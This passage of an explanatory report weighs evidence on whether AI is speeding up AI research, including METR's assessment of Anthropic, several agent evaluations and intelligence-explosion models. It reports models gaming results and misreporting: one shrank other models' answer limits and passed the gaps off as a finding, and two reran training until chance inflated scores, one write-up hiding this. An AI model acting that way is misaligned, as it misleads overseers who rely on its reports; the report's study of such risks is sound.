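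The argument starts from how uneven AI's abilities are. Models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam long before they could work as lawyers. Reed concludes that models become good at whatever they are trained to do, and that companies have to set up much of this training one skill at a time. At Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI, an engineer might spend a week building one environment to fix one failure noticed in a leading model.

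Progress also depends on the supply of practice material. Coding is unusual because the code on the internet is a record of the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet offers only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. An AI researcher could invent a method that learns ten times as much from each example, but it wouldn't help with jobs for which there are no examples.

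Reed gives two reasons to doubt that the company could simulate the missing practice. First, the automated researchers could not tell whether a simulation had improved a skill that they had never seen anyone use. Even in coding, where checking is easier, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular benchmark. Second, Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that some information, such as which of two new products people will prefer, does not exist until they choose, so no amount of intelligence can simulate it in advance.

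If this is right, a company that kept its best models to itself would hold back its own progress, because it would lose access to the problems it needed to improve them, while a competitor that released its models would learn from millions of customers. The time between internal use and public release would stay short, and the public would see the dangerous abilities develop. Reed therefore suggests that the growing policy focus on internal deployment "may well be misplaced".

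Reed calls some of these claims bombastic, and they do leave large gaps. The risk case needs AI that is good at research, sabotage and hacking. A data center is an excellent place to practice all three because the results are clear, such as whether a training method lowers the error rate or a break-in succeeds. A model could corrupt its successor without being able to run a large corporation. Reed's argument therefore counts much more against sudden superintelligence in every field than against a loss of control over systems with narrower skills.

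A company could also learn from the world without releasing its best model. It could sell a weaker model and use what customers did with it to train the stronger one. Reed even suggests that AI companies might take over industries one at a time and run the businesses themselves. If a company did this with unreleased models, those models would get all their real-world practice through internal deployment.

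Reed also doubts that automated researchers could invent a way for models to learn new jobs very quickly after deployment, because they would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare learning methods. This argument is less convincing than the rest, since a company could set aside some of the real problems it already has and test how quickly models learn them with each method.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who went on to co-found Mechanize, reached a similar conclusion through economics. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, they argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work rather than research. They argued that research and development has contributed less to past growth than people tend to assume. They also thought that an AI able to do every part of a researcher's job would have skills broad enough for most other jobs. On this view, AI would already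 be in use throughout the economy by the time companies could fully automate research, and people outside the companies would have years of experience with it.

The risk case depends most on whether AI research is automated before most of the economy, and the evidence from 2026 counts against Erdil and Barnett on this point. AI writes most of Anthropic's new code, while many other occupations have changed far less. AI research happens almost entirely on computers and at companies eager to automate it, so it could plausibly be automated before most other work. Erdil and Barnett's claim about economic value could still be correct, but a catastrophe could happen even if automating AI research creates little economic value.

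### When numbers matter more than the lead

If the skeptics are right that internal models stay only slightly ahead of public ones, the number of people who can misuse a model matters much more. Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful model to attempt mass harm. A company with 5,000 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of employing even one such person, while 100 million customers would include about 100. For the total risks to match, the average employee would have to pose 20,000 times as much risk as the average customer. Employees can often work with fewer safeguards, which makes each of them riskier, but a company can also vet them and monitor them more closely than it can monitor the public. This calculation leaves out harm by the AI agents themselves, which could be numerous inside the company and share the same flaw.

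Downloadable models make the risk from public use harder to control because no company can withdraw a model after people have downloaded it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026) described a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model analyzed security fixes that had not yet reached users and identified the flaws they repaired.

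The same test illustrates how slower progress gives defenders time. Firefox's developers had already written the fixes, but users were exposed because the fixes had not reached them. According to the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the best open-weight model matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. Defenders with access to the closed models can use this lead to find flaws before attackers with an open-weight model do. At an ordinary pace of progress, defenders get a similar head start with each generation of models. Delivering fixes faster would also help against every attacker. This is the kind of resilience that Kapoor and colleagues want.

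### Is AI bad at open-ended research?

Much of the case for late automation rests on the testable claim that AI performs far better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues describe this gap as a "growing chasm". AI has made rapid progress on checkable tasks, including hard unsolved problems in mathematics. But research also requires choosing a question, deciding what evidence would answer it and noticing when an approach has failed. If AI remains poor at this open-ended work, rising benchmark scores make full automation look closer than it is.

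Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for running experiments, and internet access, but it could not look up the unpublished answer. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as if for a leading conference.

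The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers caught many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software produced nearly all the same failures.

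The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Such tests are hard to do well. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which describes the wider project behind the experiment, found that almost every earlier test on messy real-world tasks lacked at least one basic element, such as public logs or a record of human help. Kirgis and colleagues released reviews and logs so that others could check their judgment, but held back some material because one of the original papers was still unpublished.

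### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tested AI on work closer to an ordinary job. Its researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task, although he expected this to change by the end of the decade. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Graders checked each result against a list of requirements an employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

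The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They may have met the easier requirements first, so this score does not mean that they were two-thirds of the way to automation. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on the first try, and it now partly automates that work.

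Epoch repeated the trial in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two were roughly level on the ECI, Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor's standard in analyzing a data center.

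If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's top score rose by 17 points in less than a month, while OpenAI's did not change. Either way, a model can improve a great deal on a task without its score changing until it reaches the pass mark. Many of the tasks also have little to do with building AI. A model could be bad at designing a graphic for Epoch's readers and still be very useful to a team training the next model.

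### TasteVal and the 2.3-fold advantage

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) seems to contradict these failures. It tested only the experimental part of "research taste", the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results. A model received one of eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and tried to score as high as possible. It could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip within 120 hours.

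The model described each experiment to a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same budget and coding agent, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

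The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert attempt takes 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is two. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. The estimate is imprecise because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison with experts is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an older one, Opus 5.0, and then converted the result into human terms.

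The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, which means the models have rapidly become quicker at reaching a given result. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and did not accelerate.

### Why both results can hold

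TasteVal and Epoch's trial differ most in who decides what counts as success. TasteVal supplies the problem and returns a score after an experiment, so the model can try something, see whether the score rose and adjust. Nobody can give an agent a reliable running score for whether a research plan is interesting or which finding belongs at the top of an article. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, easily checked results and warn that this may overstate how far AI has come.

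TasteVal also limits the effect of some of the model's weaknesses. A separate agent does the coding, and the work continues until the time or computing budget runs out, so the model can't quit early as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did. The final score comes from data the model never sees, so it gains less from lucky results. Epoch's tasks, by contrast, required models to gather the context, do the work and judge when it was good enough.

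Finally, speed is different from quality, and an engineer who reaches a decent result in half the time may still be unable to produce one that an employer would accept unchanged. The models' ages explain little of the conflict with Epoch's trial, because Fable 5.2 came out after Opus 5.5. They may explain more of the conflict with Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents used the much older Opus 4.8.

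Other tests support this division between running experiments and choosing them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

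The weakness at open-ended research therefore looks real, but it is a poor reason to expect decades of delay. People at a company can choose the questions and have agents do the rest, and much of AI development consists of improving measurable quantities, such as a model's error rate or the cost of running it. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Project's model. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raised the probability that better research taste alone would produce runaway progress from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the eight tasks represent research at the leading companies and that the recent trend will continue.

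AI also doesn't have to be a good researcher to cause trouble inside a company. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new training technique. The better of the two achieved only 15% of the gain from a method that human researchers had recently published. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, despite having reasoned that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing. Reports like these could mislead a company even without an intelligence explosion or a model far ahead of those available to the public.

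## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Epoch's tests, which measure what an agent can do alone on a fixed budget, don't establish whether a company with thousands of staff, far more computing power and stronger unreleased models now makes faster progress than it used to. Answering that requires the company's own records, and in the second half of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its records.

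### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's longer list of what it reviewed, which includes measurements from pretraining (learning from huge amounts of text) and reinforcement learning (practicing tasks, with rewards for success). The list also includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts about a future model.

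METR took no payment, though it used free credit for Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time of the visit, and that its chief executive called for slower progress while METR was still at work. A finding of rapid acceleration could both please investors and embarrass the company, so it is hard to guess which finding Anthropic would have preferred.

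Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact any nonpublic information from the published assessment. METR kept the right to disclose any refusals or redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, which they did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe.

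Mowshowitz infers that METR made public only the part of its argument it had permission to share, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Outsiders can study a chart of benchmark scores but have to trust METR about the rest of the evidence.

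Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear standard of success, such as making a program pass its tests. METR's other work that month suggests that the restriction to well-specified tasks matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models could therefore be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks but much more slowly in research judgment.

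### How a steeper line becomes a factor of 1.9

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If capabilities improve steadily, the scores of successive models fall close to a straight line when plotted against time, and the line gets steeper if progress speeds up. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the usual test, which fits one straight line up to a chosen date and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

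METR split the trend at October 2025 and found that the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one. On its chart the later line rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have risen by about 15. Anthropic's models therefore gained in one year what would previously have taken nearly two. The arbitrary zero point of the index doesn't affect this result, because adding 100 points to every score would leave both slopes unchanged. But the ratio measures a change in the pace of progress only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

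The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It is wide because the later line covers only a year and few models. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about METR's choice of method. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

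The result depends on where the analyst puts the bend. When Anthropic did a similar analysis in April 2026, a bend at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 gave slopes of 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the bend to the next model, Opus 4.6, raised the ratio to 4.28, because the second line then depended almost entirely on one very strong new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The analyst must also choose the shape of the trend. In its own tests for acceleration, Epoch AI compared a straight line, a line with one bend, and several smooth curves, including a quadratic and an exponential.

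The choice of models also matters. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a sudden step up at Mythos, with progress at the usual pace before and after it. The step would be important, but it wouldn't be an acceleration. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds an extra eight. That year's gain is 23 points, about one and a half times the usual, but the next year's is 15 again.

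Unreleased models continue the steeper trend after Mythos, which makes a step alone hard to believe. By Mowshowitz's account, adding the latest of them raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model to METR's 1.9. However, there could be both a step and a steeper trend. The forum user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them, so dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same models. If so, the chart contains less independent evidence than the number of data points suggests.

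The difference between 1.63 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's uncertainty. But a company that got part of its gain by training a bigger model has to train a still bigger one to repeat it, whereas a faster research process keeps producing gains.

### Why all developers together give only 1.4

When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two interpretations. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor measure of progress and the Anthropic-only ratio more reliable.

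In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with a more specific alternative, suggesting that the acceleration in Anthropic's models in late 2025 may simply be the benefit of large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year after it reached OpenAI. The industry's best scores on the public ECI began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. Companies train these models to work through a problem step by step before answering. Nearly all of the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed none that year, but their acceleration in late 2025 was about the same size. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they weren't good enough then.

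This would help explain the 1.4 figure. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so with OpenAI included it already contains most of the reasoning-model boom. That makes the earlier line steeper, so the later one looks less dramatic by comparison. This explanation would also change the forecast, because a company can catch up with a rival's training method only once.

METR partly agrees about the beginning, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but it attributes most of the continuing fast pace to AI. The persistence of the fast pace doesn't show which account is right, because OpenAI's line also stayed steep after its own bend, without help from capable agents. A detailed history of what Anthropic changed in training, and when, could settle the question. METR saw some of that history and the public did not, so its judgment deserves weight. But nostalgebraist's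 objection is the best one an outsider can make from the published data, and nothing in that data refutes it.

### What METR attributes to AI

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. METR did rule out one alternative explanation, because it found that Anthropic had not begun to scale up its training compute any faster. It also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own, so any contribution came from speeding up people's work or taking over smaller pieces of it.

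The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If progress runs at twice its old rate, each year brings one extra year's worth of progress, and AI supplies 0.8 of it. AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, and the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, it alone would have raised the pace to 1.5 times the old one.

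Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress sped up but denies that AI supplied much extra research labor must explain the speedup another way. Either some other input grew faster, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, or each unit of research effort began to yield more. Late adoption of reasoning training would be an example of higher yield.

Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. This makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased METR towards finding a doubling.

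### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes roughly ten times as much labor. This estimate depends on several assumptions, and some of them affect it strongly.

One of them is the split between computing power and algorithms. If training compute doubles *c* times in a normal year and better algorithms double efficiency *a* times, effective compute doubles *c* + *a* times a year. To double that pace while compute grows as before, algorithms must supply *c* + 2*a* doublings a year, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times as many as before and so always at least twice as many. Algorithmic progress must therefore triple if the two contributed equally, and quadruple if compute contributed twice as much as algorithms.

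Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the acceleration may be smaller than it looks and AI may not have caused all of it. The calculation assumes that a point on the AECI always corresponds to the same number of doublings in effective compute. It also assumes that compute growth has stayed constant, which METR's finding on training compute supports.

Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use to describe how two inputs combine to produce an output, to estimate how much more labor a given speedup in algorithmic progress requires. With equal weights, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to √*L* × √*K*, where *L* is research labor and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. If *K* doesn't change, labor must therefore rise by the square of the speedup, so doubling the pace requires four times as much labor.

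The weights may not be equal. If labor has weight *w* and experiment compute has weight 1 − *w*, making algorithmic progress *k* times as fast requires multiplying labor by *k* to the power 1/*w*. The table shows the labor uplift needed with other weights.

| Weight on labor | Algorithms 2 times as fast | Algorithms 2.5 times as fast | Algorithms 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
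| One-half (Cotra's assumption) | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| One-third | 8.0 | 15.6 | 27.0 |

A company needs more labor to achieve the same acceleration when labor matters less relative to experiments. To reach 2.5 times the old pace of algorithmic progress, it needs 4 times as much labor if labor's weight is two-thirds, and almost 16 times as much if the weight is one-third.

METR's uncertainty about the pace itself has an even larger effect. If we keep Cotra's equal weights and assume that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, an overall speed-up of 1.3, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, requires algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast and labor to rise by a factor of about 2.6. A speed-up of 3, the high end, requires algorithms to improve five times as fast and labor to rise 25-fold.

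Cotra's last step, from a range of four to nine to a figure of about ten, accounts for easy ideas running out. Normally, growth in staff and chips makes up for this. A company that moves twice as fast uses up two years' worth of ideas in one year, but its human staff grows only as quickly as before. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift needed to sustain the faster pace is higher after several months than when the acceleration began.

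The Cobb-Douglas formula is also optimistic, because in it more labor always helps, however scarce the chips. In reality, a team might use up its compute for experiments, after which thinking faster would help little. Davidson argues that Anthropic's experience counts against the most extreme version of this worry, in which additional labor barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. Milder limits could still appear if research speeds up further.

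### What staff say about their own speed

Cotra says her tenfold estimate fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about twelvefold. Neither number is firm, which makes the agreement less impressive. The staff reports come from polls on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and METR gave them little weight because respondents had not thought hard about their answers.

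METR had criticized such evidence before, when it was used to support a claim of low risk. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued, partly from an internal survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from that model, or any weaker one, automating research. In its May review, METR replied that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and a problematic framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

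METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before fully automating it. By the autumn, that possibility was the main subject of METR's assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument depended heavily on nonpublic evidence, including the survey, internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers outside the company saw only summaries of this evidence.

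People misjudge their own speed partly because AI changes what they choose to do. To address this, METR (2026) asked separately, in a survey of AI use, about speed (how much less time a task takes) and value (how much more useful the resulting work is to the person or their team). A researcher who used to make two charts a day and now makes ten is five times as fast at making charts, but the research has hardly sped up if nobody would have bothered with the eight extra charts before.

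In the first half of 2025, METR measured the effect of AI tools with an experiment rather than self-reports. Experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, and they tended to overestimate how much the tools helped. By February 2026, however, METR (2026) had concluded that newer models do speed developers up.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up developers, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data are unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI, and those who refused were probably the ones AI helps most. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, because fewer developers are willing to work without them. METR had also cut the pay from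 $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. It also could not tell how long a task took when a developer had several agents working on different tasks at once.

### What code and task counts add

Lines of code can be counted without relying on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

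Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose also that every hour of other work needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instant and researchers spent all their time on the other work, they would do only twice as much of it and need only twice as much code. If they produce eight times as much, some of the extra code must be replacing other work. For instance, a researcher might test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

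If code and other work can replace each other as freely as in the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas formula, then eight times the code with the same amount of other work produces √8 (about 2.8) times as much research. If they can hardly replace each other, this uplift falls towards two. In a variant of the model published by METR (2026), AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

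The same note lists ways this could be wrong. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. It may write huge amounts of code that nobody would have written before and that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Researchers may also have AI write code that contributes nothing, for instance because doing so is fun. These are serious possibilities, and Kwa says others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

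An uplift of about 2.5 is much less than Cotra's ten. Part of the gap may be real growth, since Kwa used figures from the second quarter and Cotra was writing in November. But the two estimates also imply quite different rates of overall progress. With Cotra's equal weights, and with compute and algorithms contributing equally, an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's statement, when it released Mythos Preview, that the overall speed-up was well short of double.

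By Anthropic's count, the share of research and development work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. This share is harder to interpret than either of the previous figures. If AI did 26% of a fixed workload without taking up anyone's time and didn't help with the rest, people would still have to do the other 74%, so the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be larger because AI also helps with work that people still supervise closely, or smaller if much of the 26% is work that Anthropic's staff would otherwise have skipped.

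All of these measures rose during 2026, so it is hard to argue that AI contributes nothing. But none of them can show whether AI doubled progress or increased it by a third. The AECI is better evidence on that question, despite its problems, because it measures how capable the models became rather than how busy people were while making them.

### A safety threshold that depends on a forecast

Whether the speedup amounts to a doubling matters under Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to how capable its models become, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions for meeting it. The first is that Anthropic observes *or expects* overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the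 research. The second is that the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure of this than before. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to register further improvement.

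METR read a private version of the report and found it less reassuring than the public one. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It objected that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement could be true and still leave readers thinking that the threshold was far off. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, so the dispute was about how close the company was to its own threshold.

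METR's later estimate of a doubled pace doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by October, because the two use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. Suppose Anthropic's models gained an average of 15 points a year over METR's period but 17 during their fastest sustained stretch. A new pace of 29 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.7 times the fastest rate. AI's share of the speedup is also debatable, and METR's guess of 80% would make AI's own contribution slightly less than a doubling. Cotra nevertheless concluded from the policy and METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already.

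In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement therefore doesn't confirm METR's finding that progress had already doubled.

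Because the policy includes the words "or expect", a forecast can create a safety obligation before the danger arrives. Suppose two companies now do research at 1.8 times their old pace. One expects its next model to raise this to 2.2, and the other expects no change. Their capabilities are the same today, but only the first would have crossed a threshold like Anthropic's and would have to treat doubled progress as a present concern.

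Writing a rule this way makes sense because better security and monitoring take months to build, and a company that waits until it has measured a doubling over several models may already have used the faster pace to train the next one. The weakness is that the company makes the forecast, holds most of the evidence for it and decides how much of that evidence to publish. To avoid the obligation, a company could forecast slightly slower research progress, and outsiders would have trouble showing that it was wrong. METR's visit to Anthropic shows one way to make that harder, since METR's team saw the company's internal forecasts alongside the data. But METR was there at Anthropic's invitation and left on October 29.

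## Whether the speed-up would feed on itself

The internal-deployment risk case depends on AI research continuing to accelerate after its pace has doubled. The usual argument that it would is based on a feedback loop in software. Automated researchers find a way to make models more efficient. The company can then run more of these researchers on the chips it already has, or train better ones, and the larger or better workforce finds the next improvement sooner. Because the loop needs no new chips, people call the result a software intelligence explosion.

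Loops like this are common in technology. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for example, and no explosion has followed. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because AI could do much more of the work. A better design tool speeds up only the part of an engineer's job that uses it, but if AI did the entire job, each improvement to the AI would speed up all of it.

Chan and colleagues estimated how many AI researchers one company could run. They started with the roughly ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that OpenAI alone can generate in a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between two million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way.

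However, a workforce of that size could produce just one big jump in the pace of research. An explosion would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner, even as the easy ideas run out.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists have a standard equation for this kind of race. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips, and let *E* be research effort. Then:

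growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*ᵃ × *A*⁻ᵇ

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast each time *A* doubles.

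While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *E* grows with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *E* with *A*, and letting *c* absorb the conversion, gives:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*ᵃ⁻ᵇ

As software improves, the growth rate rises if *a* is larger than *b* and falls if *a* is smaller. The returns to research effort, *r*, are *a* divided by *b*, so progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1.

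Suppose *b* is 0.5. If *r* is 1.4, then *a* is 0.7 and the growth rate scales with *A* to the power 0.2, so each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 15%. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. If *r* is 0.7, then *a* is 0.35 and the exponent is −0.15, so each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 10%. If the first doubling again takes six months, the next three take 6.7, 7.4 and 8.2 months. In this second case, AI still improves itself without human help, but a little more slowly with each doubling.

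The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If *b* were 1 and *a* were 1.4, *r* would still be 1.4, but each doubling would raise the growth rate by 32%.

The equation is cruder than it looks because it treats better researchers as if they were more researchers. This works well enough for improvements that let a model run on less compute. Other improvements make training more efficient, so the company gets a more capable model for the same compute, and applying the equation then requires an estimate of how many extra researchers the added capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to capability, which they call potentially questionable. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, gains in capability are worth more than the equation allows.

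### How researchers estimate the returns

Estimates of *r* are based on data from the period when people did the research. If software efficiency grows at a constant rate, the benefit of extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so *a* times the growth rate of effort equals *b* times the growth rate of efficiency. This makes *r* equal to the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, *r* would be 1.5.

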